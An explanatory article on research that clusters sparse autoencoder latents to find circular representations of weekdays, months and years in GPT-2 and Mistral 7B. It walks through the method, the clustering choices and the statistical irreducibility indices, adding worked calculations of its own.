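# Circular and multidimensional features found by clustering sparse autoencoder latents

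## Background: features as directions, and earlier signs of circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, in calendar order. The researchers found these circles using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into many simple parts. They grouped the parts that point in similar directions, and in some groups the parts together formed a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, whereas much of the earlier research on language models' internals had assumed that each thing a model represents corresponds to a single direction.

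### Activation vectors and their geometry

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this list has 768 entries. Researchers usually take these vectors from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2, the sum starts as a vector for the token plus a vector for its position. A list of 768 numbers is also a point in 768-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers describe these vectors in terms of directions, angles and shapes.

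Researchers mostly compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Activation vectors can have 768 dimensions, too many to plot directly, so pictures of them nearly always use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along two or three of these directions often preserves most of the variation, but an interesting shape can lie in a component that accounts for little of it.

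A feature is a variable that the model represents, such as whether the text is in Arabic or which weekday it mentions. Features mostly do not correspond to single neurons. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

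### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a network representing more features than it has neurons by assigning features to directions in activation space. In 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular.

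Storing more features than dimensions depends on most features being absent most of the time. Bau's lecture notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), describe the experiment that popularized the idea, *Toy Models of Superposition* by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They invented artificial features, chose how often each one was zero, and trained tiny networks to compress the features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features when features were active most of the time. When features were rarely active and the network had a nonlinear step, it kept more features than the narrow layer had dimensions, but their directions were no longer perpendicular, so one feature could interfere with the reading of another.

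Suppose that at most k features are active at once, each with strength at most 1, and that a feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's unit-length direction. If the dot product of any two feature directions is smaller than ε/k in absolute value, the other active features together leak less than ε into the reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) builds on this to show that, for a fixed error, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for m features. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

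If activation vectors really are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the vectors alone. This is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rebuilds an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant offset. Each term belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder's dictionary: dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, the fixed vector it adds to the reconstruction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active on x. The autoencoder computes fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A latent is thus either silent or adds some positive amount of its one direction. Training searches for the weights that make the following loss small over a large collection of activation vectors:

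‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many latents active at once, and λ sets its strength. Bricken and colleagues used this form. Engels and colleagues write the penalty as a count of active latents, but gradient-based training cannot work with a count, so in practice a smoother function replaces it.

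Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors of 512 numbers each, taken from the neurons of a one-layer model rather than from its residual stream. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Many latents had a recognisable meaning; one responded to Arabic script, and another to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. This impressed people, with good reason, because the loss does not measure meaning or what the model later does with the vector.

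Papers also call latents dictionary elements, atoms or "SAE features". The last name is unfortunate because it confuses a variable in the model with a unit in the tool people use to study the model. Whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question, and for the circular features, individual latents do not match.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis underlies all this work. It has historically combined two claims, which Engels and colleagues separate. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it lies along a single direction and only its strength varies. The second is that a model's activation vectors are sparse sums of such features. An activation vector x can then be written as x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where each v is a fixed vector, each f is a number, and most of the f values are zero for any given text.

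Days of the week illustrate the first claim, that features are one-dimensional. If it holds, a model has two obvious ways to store the day. It can give each day its own direction, as seven yes-or-no features, or it can place the days along one line, which puts Sunday at the far end from Monday although they are neighbours. A circle keeps the days in their cyclic order, but it needs two numbers, cos(2πa/7) and sin(2πa/7) for day number a, because neither preserves that order alone. If Monday is day 0, the cosine is the same for Tuesday (a = 1) and Sunday (a = 6), while the sine puts Monday between Thursday (a = 3) and Friday (a = 4). Engels and colleagues question only this first claim. They still treat a representation as a sum of features, but allow some of those features to be planes or other low-dimensional pieces.

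This division came later than the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues report in a footnote that it became the consensus through a discussion prompted by an earlier version of their manuscript. Garg and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, into linear representation, where the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility, where one dot product is enough to read out a feature. They define a feature as a function that assigns a single number to each text, so their features are one-dimensional by definition.

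By early 2024 there were decent reasons to believe both claims. The oldest came from word vectors, lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec learned from which words occur together. Some directions in the space of these vectors matched meanings. Later researchers trained linear probes, which try to read a variable off an activation vector with a simple weighted sum. Engels and colleagues list what this and related work found in networks trained to predict the next token: the truth of a statement, the longitude of a place, a person's year of birth, and the state of an Othello board. The Othello result probably supported the hypothesis more than an easy success would have. According to Bricken and colleagues, the first team to study the network found features that seemed not to be directions, and Neel Nanda then found another way to describe the features under which they were directions.

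Other researchers changed a model's behaviour by altering its activation vectors along a chosen direction. The *Toy Models* paper, quoted by Garg and colleagues, also gave an argument from architecture. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step, which it could not do if the feature were stored in a more complicated way. The readable latents of sparse autoencoders then seemed to confirm that features are directions.

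This is good evidence that many features are directions, but much weaker evidence that all of them are. Probing for a single number means fitting one direction and measuring how well it predicts that number. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations using only single directions. Both methods will therefore return single directions even where the model's representation is circular, and a researcher who examines latents one at a time is unlikely to notice.

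### Earlier signs of circles

Several researchers had seen circular features before May 2024. The clearest cases came from small networks trained only on modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to add numbers modulo 53. At first it memorised its training examples, and PCA of the vectors it had learned for the 53 numbers showed no structure. Later it began to answer new examples correctly, and by the time it answered all of them correctly, PCA showed the numbers on a circle. Two of the paper's authors, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, later co-wrote the 2024 paper.

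Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does with its circles. Theirs had one layer and added modulo 113. It turned each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle at angle wa, for five different values of w, each a multiple of 2π/113. It then combined the points for a and b by the identities of school trigonometry,

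cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine, which comes to the same thing as turning one point by the other's angle. Each candidate answer c received a score built from terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), and these all peak together at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it slightly improved. That is strong evidence that this network computes with circles, but the network had a single task, and the task itself goes round in a circle. Even here the origin of the shape is still a research question: *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) takes up why a network that sees only class labels should arrive at exactly this representation.

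There was less evidence of circles in language models trained on ordinary text. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) examined the 1,024 vectors that GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position in the text. In the smallest version, three PCA directions accounted for 90% of the vectors' variance, and in those three dimensions the vectors traced a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. The helix was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models he plotted. However, it represents a token's position rather than its meaning, and Gibson (2025) notes that modern models no longer add position vectors in this way.

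In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied how language models count up by one and found directions that each respond to numbers equal modulo 10, such as 3, 13 and 23. Each is still a single direction, but the last digit wraps around, which hints at a circle. Engels and colleagues mention another case, a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2, but the researchers who found it concluded that the model did not use it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they were not the first to find a circular feature in a language model. They claim as new that their circles stand for concepts in the text and that the models compute with them.

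The remaining precursor is speculation from sparse autoencoder research itself. Bricken and colleagues had noticed that latents come in clusters. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 text, the dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Related latents had small angles between their decoder directions. The main conjecture was that the model packs many similar features tightly together, and that a larger dictionary separates more of them. But Bricken and colleagues also speculated that the values of one feature may lie on a manifold, a curved low-dimensional set of points, in which case a cluster may be a single feature that the autoencoder has split into pieces. Small angles do not distinguish these cases, because near-duplicate features and neighbouring stretches of a curve both produce them. To tell the cases apart, one has to plot what the whole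 cluster reconstructs together.

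## Searching trained models: how the clusters were found and what they contained

Engels and colleagues plotted about 500 clusters from GPT-2 and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B in this way. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both models, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Most of the other plots showed nothing they found interesting.

### From a dictionary to a picture

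A slide by Engels and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICLR divides the search into four steps: train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, cluster its decoder directions, rebuild activation vectors from one cluster at a time, and look for multidimensional features in the results. The meaning of the text is used only in the last step, when a person looks at plots.

The clustering step compares the latents' decoder directions by cosine similarity. Two random directions in d dimensions usually have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.036 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.016 for Mistral's 4,096. Two latents with a similarity of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, are therefore much closer together than random directions usually are. The researchers grouped the latents by these similarities, using a different clustering algorithm for each model.

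They then rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster at a time. Suppose that a cluster C consists of latents that respond to weekdays. The researchers run the autoencoder on an activation vector x as usual, set every latent outside C to zero, and add up the rest:

r(x) = the sum of fᵢ(x)·dᵢ over the latents i in C

This sum is the cluster reconstruction, and it leaves out the constant offset b. The researchers skip tokens on which no latent in C is active, since the reconstruction would be zero.

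The restriction matters because an activation vector encodes many things at once. At the token "Monday", it encodes the day but also the token's position and the topic of the sentence, among other things. In the GPT-2 autoencoder that the researchers searched, 57 latents are active on an average token, and presumably only a few of them relate to weekdays. Setting the others to zero removes most of the information that would obscure the weekday structure.

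Each point in the plot represents one occurrence of a token in real text. Plotting the decoder directions instead would give one point per latent. For GPT-2's weekdays, PCA of the decoder directions also puts the days in order, but much less clearly. Individual weekday latents tend to be active on several days with different strengths, and only the reconstruction combines them in the proportions that the autoencoder uses.

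Finally, the researchers apply PCA to the reconstructed points, plot them along the leading components and colour them by token. They then look for shapes such as circles, and can hover over a point to read its token and context. The paper also offers an automatic alternative, which ranks clusters using two statistical tests for irreducible features. GPT-2's weekday cluster ranked ninth.

### Why a circle should fill one cluster

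Grouping latents by direction can find a circle only if the autoencoder represents it with latents that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty makes this likely. Two latents are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for almost every point, which increases the penalty. With more latents, each can point at one stretch of the circle and reconstruct it alone or with a neighbour. Adding latents also shrinks the angles between neighbours, so a clustering algorithm should group them together. The argument depends on the dictionary being large enough, and the feature common enough, for the autoencoder to reconstruct the circle at all.

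How much the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by using more latents depends on how the penalty is defined. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes a circle of radius 1, decoder directions of length 1, a penalty equal to the sum of the activations, and exact reconstruction of every point. With two latents, the activations must add up to at least 2 on average. With n evenly spaced latents and no offset, the lowest possible average is tan(π/n)/(π/n), which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.03 for ten and 1.006 for 24. The sum can never fall below 1, because the latents have to produce a vector of length 1, so most of the reduction comes from the first few latents.

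The formula that Engels and colleagues write down instead penalizes the number of active latents. Exact reconstruction then takes two latents almost everywhere on the circle, however many the dictionary has, but a single latent per point can reconstruct the circle with a small error. With ten latents, using only the nearest one leaves a squared error of at most 0.10, and with 24 it leaves at most 0.02. Because extra latents keep reducing this error, adding more of them remains useful for longer.

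Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) later tested the argument in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They trained autoencoders on points from a circle, penalizing the sum of the activations. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions spread around the circle and each latent was active on its own arc. The total loss fell as the number of latents grew, and it could take dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling. This supports the claim that an autoencoder will use many latents to represent a circle, although the reductions in loss were small.

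The result depended on all the points being equally far from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off early and the latents did not tile the shape. This is probably because a latent activates only above a threshold. On a circle with a fixed radius, a high threshold confines each latent to a narrow arc. If the radius varies, the same threshold keeps the latent off for points near the centre and lets it activate over a wide arc for points farther out, so the latents no longer divide the circle into separate arcs.

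### Artificial circles

Before searching GPT-2 and Mistral, Engels and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The simplest dataset was a set of points spread evenly over one circle in two dimensions. They trained two autoencoders on it, one with two latents and one with ten.

Latents only add positive amounts, so two latents can only reconstruct points inside a wedge whose corner is the offset b. For the wedge to cover the whole circle, its corner has to lie outside the circle. The trained autoencoder used the offset to shift its reconstruction into place, and it needed both latents for every point. With ten latents, the offset was close to zero, the directions spread out around the whole circle, and only some latents were active on each point.

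Rotating all ten directions by the same angle would give an equally good solution, so where one latent's part of the circle ends and the next begins is arbitrary.

The second dataset tested the full procedure. It contained two circles in a ten-dimensional space, one in the plane of the first two coordinates and one in the plane of the next two. Each data point was equally likely to lie on either circle. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 64 latents, and those that remained in use each lay almost exactly in one of the two planes.

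The researchers grouped the latents using spectral clustering, which treats the similarities between them as a network and cuts it into a chosen number of groups, so that strong connections mostly stay inside the groups. With two groups, each contained exactly the latents of one plane. The reconstructions from these groups reproduced the two original circles almost perfectly.

This shows that the procedure can work, but the test was easy. The two planes were perpendicular, no data point contained both circles, and the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to make. An activation vector in a language model contains many features, and nobody knows how many groups there should be. Angles may also be the wrong thing to compare in harder cases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that one has to identify a manifold's latents from their activations alone.

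### GPT-2: days, months and years

For GPT-2, the researchers used autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had trained and published. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) describes twelve of them, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Each has 24,576 latents, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents' activations.

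Engels and colleagues searched layer 7, where the autoencoder explains 93% of the variance of the activation vectors. When Bloom replaced these vectors with their reconstructions, the model's average prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to 3.45. The autoencoder therefore preserves most of the information the model uses at this layer, but a search through the latents cannot find features in the part it loses.

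The researchers again used spectral clustering, this time with 1,000 groups averaging about 25 latents each. The algorithm assigns every latent to a group, even if no other latent is very similar to it. They then ranked the groups by the mean cosine similarity between members and plotted the top 500.

One of these plots shows the seven days of the week in order around a circle, and another shows the twelve months the same way. A third shows the years of the twentieth century, which, unlike days and months, do not repeat in a cycle.

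Words with similar uses tend to have similar representations, so it is unsurprising that the weekday latents form a cluster. The order of the days around the ring is more surprising. Seven items can be arranged on a ring in 360 ways, and twelve in almost 20 million, ignoring starting point and direction. Someone who looks at hundreds of plots might find the weekdays in order by luck, though few of the plots would contain seven separate groups. Luck cannot explain the order of the months, or the fact that both orders also appeared in a second model.

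The circle appears in a plot of the second and third principal components. The first component tracks intensity, meaning how strongly the cluster as a whole is active on a token. Points with higher intensity lie further along this first axis and further away from it, so in three dimensions the points form a cone. The circle is visible when the cone is viewed along its axis. A plot of only the first two components shows the cone from the side, which might hide the circle.

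The cone also qualifies the argument from sparsity, because points on a cone lie on a circle whose radius varies, and in experiments by Michaud and colleagues, a varying radius stopped the autoencoders from tiling. They note that if real features vary in this way, tiling may be less of a problem for them than for perfect circles. The weekday cluster does contain several latents, but their number may be modest, and they may have a different cause from the one the argument gives.

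One researcher picked out twelve of the 500 clusters as possibly having interesting structure. Besides the clusters for days and months, there were two for years, one of which may represent the year within the century as a circle. Four clusters involved quantities. One ordered numbers by value along a component, and another covered amounts of money, with dollars and cents possibly on different components. A third held tokens such as "000", "million" and "billion", and the fourth contained the hyphen in number ranges, ordered by the first number. Each of the remaining four covered a pair of opposites: left and right, up and down, long and short, and Republican and Democrat.

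Even among these interesting clusters from the GPT-2 search, most fit the one-dimensional picture well. Ordering numbers by value needs only one direction, and so does contrasting up with down. Amounts of money might need two, but if dollars and cents vary independently, they can be treated as two separate features. Only the calendar clusters had a shape that clearly did not reduce to one-dimensional features.

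### Mistral 7B: a graph of neighbours

Mistral 7B has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Engels and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for layers 8, 16 and 24 on more than one billion tokens. They report the results of the cluster search for layer 8. Each autoencoder has 65,536 latents, about 1,000 of which ended up dead, meaning they were never active.

The Mistral autoencoders were trained with a penalty equal to the sum of the square roots of the activations, whereas GPT-2's used the plain sum. The square root raises the penalty when similar latents share a contribution. If one latent contributes 1, the penalty is 1 in both cases. If two nearly identical latents contribute 0.5 each, the plain sum is still 1, but the sum of the square roots is 1.41. Training therefore pushed the Mistral autoencoders more strongly toward using one latent at a time, which is the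 situation the argument from sparsity describes.

A full table of similarities for 65,536 latents has more than four billion entries, and the researchers found it difficult to run spectral clustering on all the latents at once. They instead wrote a simpler algorithm that links each latent to its two closest neighbours by cosine similarity, then deletes every link with a similarity below 0.5. The clusters are the groups of latents that remain connected.

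This algorithm suits a circle because it can group latents that do not resemble each other, as long as a chain of close neighbours connects them. Latents on opposite sides of a circle can therefore end up in one cluster even if they point in opposite directions.

Whether the chain holds depends on the number of latents and on how much their directions have in common. As an illustration that does not come from the paper, if n latents are evenly spaced on a flat circle around the origin, neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/n). With seven latents, the similarity between neighbours is 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5, so all seven form one cluster even though the most distant pairs have a similarity of −0.90. With five latents, it is only 0.31, so none are linked and the circle is split into five separate latents.

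Now suppose that the directions also share a component perpendicular to the circle, as they would in a cone. If this component is s times as long as the radius of the circle, the similarity between neighbours becomes

(s² + cos(360°/n)) / (s² + 1)

When the shared component is as long as the radius, s is 1 and neighbouring latents in a set of five have a cosine similarity of 0.65, so the method keeps the links between them. It therefore finds a cone more easily than a flat circle with the same number of latents.

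The GPT-2 search also favoured cones, because it ranked clusters by mean similarity. For seven latents spaced evenly on a flat circle, the mean over all pairs is −0.17, which would put the cluster near the bottom of the ranking. If the latents also share a component as long as the circle's radius, the mean rises to 0.42. A flat circle in GPT-2 could therefore have been among the 500 clusters that were not plotted.

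The limit of two neighbours per latent could also split a feature across several clusters. Two links are just enough to close a ring when a latent's nearest neighbours lie on either side of it. But if the autoencoder had learned three near-copies of a latent for each weekday, each copy would link only to the other two, and the weekday latents would form seven separate clusters. This did not happen to the weekdays in Mistral, where allowing more or fewer neighbours made little difference.

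### What the Mistral clusters contained

The algorithm returned about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each, and the researchers inspected about 2,000 of them. They again found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. They did not report a circle of years or any other feature in Mistral that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

The Mistral circles included some words that the GPT-2 circles did not. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for the seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. These words do not name individual days or months, so if the circles only arranged seven or twelve separate labels, there would be no reason to expect the words to fall in the right gaps.

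A word can fall between two months on the circle without having its own latent. If "winter" partly activates a latent for December and a latent for January, their sum points between the two months. The autoencoder computes these activations from Mistral's vector for the token, so the position still gives some information about how the model represents winter. It suggests that positions between the months have meaning, although a few intermediate words are not enough to show that the whole circle is continuous.

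### How much depends on the settings

A cluster that appeared only at one threshold would be poor evidence, so Engels and colleagues reran the algorithm on Mistral with different thresholds and numbers of neighbours and compared the resulting clusters with their original weekday cluster. They measured the match using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents two clusters share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical clusters and 0 for clusters with no latents in common.

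At low thresholds, nearly all the latents formed one giant cluster in which the weekday latents could not be distinguished, while at high thresholds nearly every latent was in a cluster of its own. The weekday cluster was identifiable between these extremes, over a range that the researchers consider reasonably stable.

The weekday cluster is therefore not an accident of setting the threshold to 0.5. However, the comparison started from a cluster whose contents the researchers already knew. It doesn't show how to choose a threshold for an unknown feature, and the worked example above suggests that different features may need different thresholds. A flat circle with five latents would require a threshold below 0.31, and the algorithm might merge many unrelated clusters at that level.

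The choice of similarity measure mattered more. The researchers found no interesting clusters when they grouped latents by how often they were active on the same tokens. They again used Jaccard similarity, which here is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

It is not clear why this failed, but the sparsity penalty is one plausible reason. Under that penalty, two latents that cover opposite sides of a circle may never fire on the same token, even though they belong to the same feature. Neighbouring latents would still overlap, so the idea might still work. Engels and colleagues expect a large improvement from combining the two measures, for example by using the larger one as the strength of the link between two latents.

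Another team's paper, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, clusters decoder directions from autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 small and of Gemma-2B, a language model from Google. Its algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions and can leave isolated points out of every cluster. The team found many clusters with a recognisable theme, which suggests that grouping latents by direction does not depend on the particular algorithms that Engels and colleagues chose. The team plotted the decoder directions with UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two while trying to keep close neighbours close. The resulting map shows which latents belong together but not the shape that they jointly reconstruct, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the circles.

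### Few circles among many clusters

The search found three circles in about 500 GPT-2 clusters (0.6%) and two in about 2,000 Mistral clusters (0.1%). Engels and colleagues list this low yield as a limitation, since they do not know whether the models have few interpretable multidimensional features or the clustering failed to find others.

The low yield is weak evidence that such features are rare. The search covered one layer of each model and used autoencoders that were small by later standards. The researchers also left about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 700 Mistral clusters uninspected. The method could miss a feature at every stage. The autoencoder might not reconstruct it, the clustering algorithm might scatter its latents over several clusters or bury them in a large one, and the person inspecting the clusters might not recognise the shape. This reliance on a person's judgement also affects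 how far the search can be called unsupervised.

A cluster could be correct and still show no clear structure in these plots. For GPT-2, the researchers plotted the first four principal components two at a time. A circle that lies in one of those planes is easy to spot, but a surface that curves through three or four dimensions may look like a shapeless cloud in every plot. A circle in the fifth and sixth components would not show up at all.

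## Theory and statistical tests: when several dimensions make one feature, and whether that is still linear

A plot showing the weekdays in a ring is not enough to establish a two-dimensional feature, because any two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane when plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a criterion for when several dimensions form a single feature, preferably one that a computer could apply to a set of points without information about their meaning.

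### How a feature can come apart

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of some dimension to certain inputs. The feature is active only on those inputs. For example, a one-dimensional feature could assign each number token its value, so it would be active on "7" and "42" but not on "cat". Some inputs are more common than others in ordinary text, which gives each feature a probability distribution over its values. The criterion for whether several dimensions make one feature depends only on the shape of that distribution.

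A feature f is reducible if some rotation R and some shift c turn it into two parts,

Rf + c = (a, b)

and the parts a and b are either independent or never active together. Engels and colleagues call the independent case separable. The joint distribution is then the product of the separate ones:

p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

The researchers' example is the latitude and longitude of place names. A model might store both whenever a text mentions a city, and the cities would spread over a plane like a map. But if latitude carries no information about longitude, they see no reason to treat the plane as one feature rather than two that often occur together.

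They call the other case a mixture. With some probability w, b is zero and the point varies only along a; otherwise, the point lies somewhere else. Their example is the breed of a dog, stored with a separate axis for each breed. A text about a poodle has a nonzero value on the poodle axis and zeros on all the others, so the many dimensions are just separate yes-or-no features, only one of which is active at a time.

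A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Rotation matters because the original axes can hide a simple structure. If points fill a tilted rectangle evenly, their horizontal and vertical positions are related, but rotating the rectangle upright removes the relation. Similarly, a normally distributed, or bell-shaped, cloud of points can be made separable in any number of dimensions, because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

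An evenly covered circle fails both conditions at every angle. Its coordinates satisfy a² + b² = 1, so a determines b up to its sign. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no line can contain a sizeable share of the points.

Taken literally, though, the definition gives some odd results. Latitude and longitude are not independent in text, because places are mostly on land. A town at 30 degrees north could be in Texas, Egypt or China, while towns at 40 degrees south are nearly all in South America, Australia or New Zealand. The map would therefore be irreducible after all under the strict condition. Conversely, even a perfect ring of weekdays would arguably be reducible, because it meets the strict condition for a mixture. The ring consists of seven exact points in a plane, and a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution.

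Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not meet the conditions exactly, and they replace the yes-or-no definition with two indices that allow for degrees.

### The two indices

The separability index S(f) measures how far the parts are from being independent. It uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b:

I(a; b) = the sum over all a and b of p(a, b)·log₂[ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

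Mutual information is zero exactly when a and b are independent. The separability index S(f) is the smallest mutual information that any rotation gives. A high index therefore means that the feature does not separate, which makes the name slightly confusing.

In two dimensions, a single angle determines the rotation, and the researchers try 1,000 angles. They centre the points, rescale them so that the average squared coordinate is 1, and divide the area from −3 to 3 on both axes into a 40-by-40 grid. They use the share of points in each cell as p(a, b), and the row and column totals of these shares as p(a) and p(b). They compute the mutual information at each angle and keep the smallest value.

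These estimates are too high when there are few points, because a thin scatter over 1,600 cells looks patterned by chance. By a standard approximation, the error for independent coordinates is at most about 0.1 bits with 10,000 points, and it grows as the number of points falls. A cluster that responds to rare tokens could therefore score slightly too high.

The mixture index measures how many of the points a single line can collect:

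M(f) = the largest value, over all v and c, of P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

In a plane, v·f + c = 0 is a line, and |v·f + c| is a point's distance from it if v has length 1. The square root is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the points from that line. The formula gives the share of points inside a narrow strip around the line, with a width proportional to this typical distance. If b is zero with probability w, a strip along the line b = 0 contains all the points where b is zero, so the index is at least w. High values therefore indicate a mixture. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 when ranking clusters.

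Finding the best strip is harder than finding the best angle. The researchers use gradient descent, which improves v and c in small steps by following a slope, but the number of points inside a strip changes in jumps and gives no slope to follow. They therefore replace the strip's sharp edge with a gradual one, let it sharpen over 10,000 steps, and report the exact share of points inside the final strip. Gradient descent can settle on a strip that is good but not the best, which makes the index too low and the points look less like a mixture than they are.

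They also considered a different definition, based on how the model uses a representation. It applies to any subspace where replacing an activation vector's part in that subspace with the part from another prompt makes the model give the other prompt's answer. Such a subspace is multidimensional if no smaller one has this property. It is reducible if one can split it into two perpendicular subspaces of the same kind, run the model on each part separately, add the outputs, and still get the same answer.

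This is closer to what most people want to know, which is whether the model treats the dimensions as a unit. But it requires a set of prompts with known answers, so it can't be used in a search that starts without any. The researchers chose the statistical definition for that reason.

### What simple shapes score

The reference values below make the indices easier to judge. They are calculated from the formulas with ε = 0.1 and, for the separability index, the grid just described. They do not come from the paper.

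| Points in the plane | Mixture index | Separability index, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Round, normally distributed cloud | 0.08 | 0 |
| Evenly covered circle | 0.22 | somewhat over 2 |
| Twelve corners of a regular dodecagon | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| Seven corners of a regular heptagon | 0.29 | 1.95 |
| Two spread-out features that never co-occur | at least 0.5 | at most 1 |

For a circle of radius 1, the strip that contains the most points lies along the edge, where the circle runs nearly parallel to it. A strip through the centre contains under 5% of the points. A line at distance t from the centre has a typical distance of √(0.5 + t²) from the points, and the strip around it extends 0.1 times that distance to either side. When the strip's outer edge just touches the circle, t is 0.887 and the strip covers an arc of 79 degrees, or 22% of the circumference.

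A strip can always contain two of a heptagon's seven corners, but not three, because three neighbouring corners need a strip 0.38 wide and no strip that reaches the corners is wider than 0.25. The index is therefore 2/7. A dodecagon's neighbouring corners are closer together, so three fit and the index is 3/12. Two features that never co-occur form a cross. At least one of them accounts for at least half of the points, and a strip along its axis contains all of those points, so the index is at least 1/2.

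One index would not be enough, because the cloud in the top row has a lower mixture index than the circle but is perfectly separable.

The heptagon's separability index is high mainly because the grid separates its corners, not because of its particular shape. At most angles, each of the seven corners falls in its own column and row, so the column determines the row and the two axes share log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, of information. The shared information is smallest when three pairs of corners line up in three columns, but it is still 1.95 bits.

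Seven points scattered without any pattern behave much like a heptagon. If no row or column contains more than two of them at any angle, the axes always share at least 1.1 bits. Engels and colleagues describe 0.37 bits as a medium value for one of their artificial shapes and treat anything below 0.5 as a sign of separability. The mixture index of the scattered points is at least 2/7, since a line passes through any two of them, and it rises to 3/7 if a third point lies close to that line. An irregular arrangement may well score somewhat worse than a heptagon, but it will still score far better than a shapeless cloud.

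So the indices cannot detect a circle as such. They cannot detect calendar order either, because neither formula uses the names of the days. Shuffling the seven names among the seven corners would leave both indices unchanged.

Suppose a model stored the weekdays like the dog breeds, with a separate axis for each day. In the full seven dimensions, the mixture index would be 6/7, because a flat slice can contain six of the seven days, and the test would correctly identify a mixture. But the researchers apply the test to two-dimensional projections, where the days are only seven points. The tests could easily give a high score to the arrangement that the one-dimensional picture predicts. The evidence against that arrangement has to come from the order of the days around the ring, which a person noticed in the plots.

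### Where the calendar clusters ranked

For each of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, Engels and colleagues projected the cluster reconstructions onto four planes, spanned by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. They computed the separability and mixture indices in each plane and averaged each index over the four planes. They then ranked the clusters by the separability index times one minus the mixture index, so a cluster ranks high only if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

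On this score the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. On an alternative score, the days ranked 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th.

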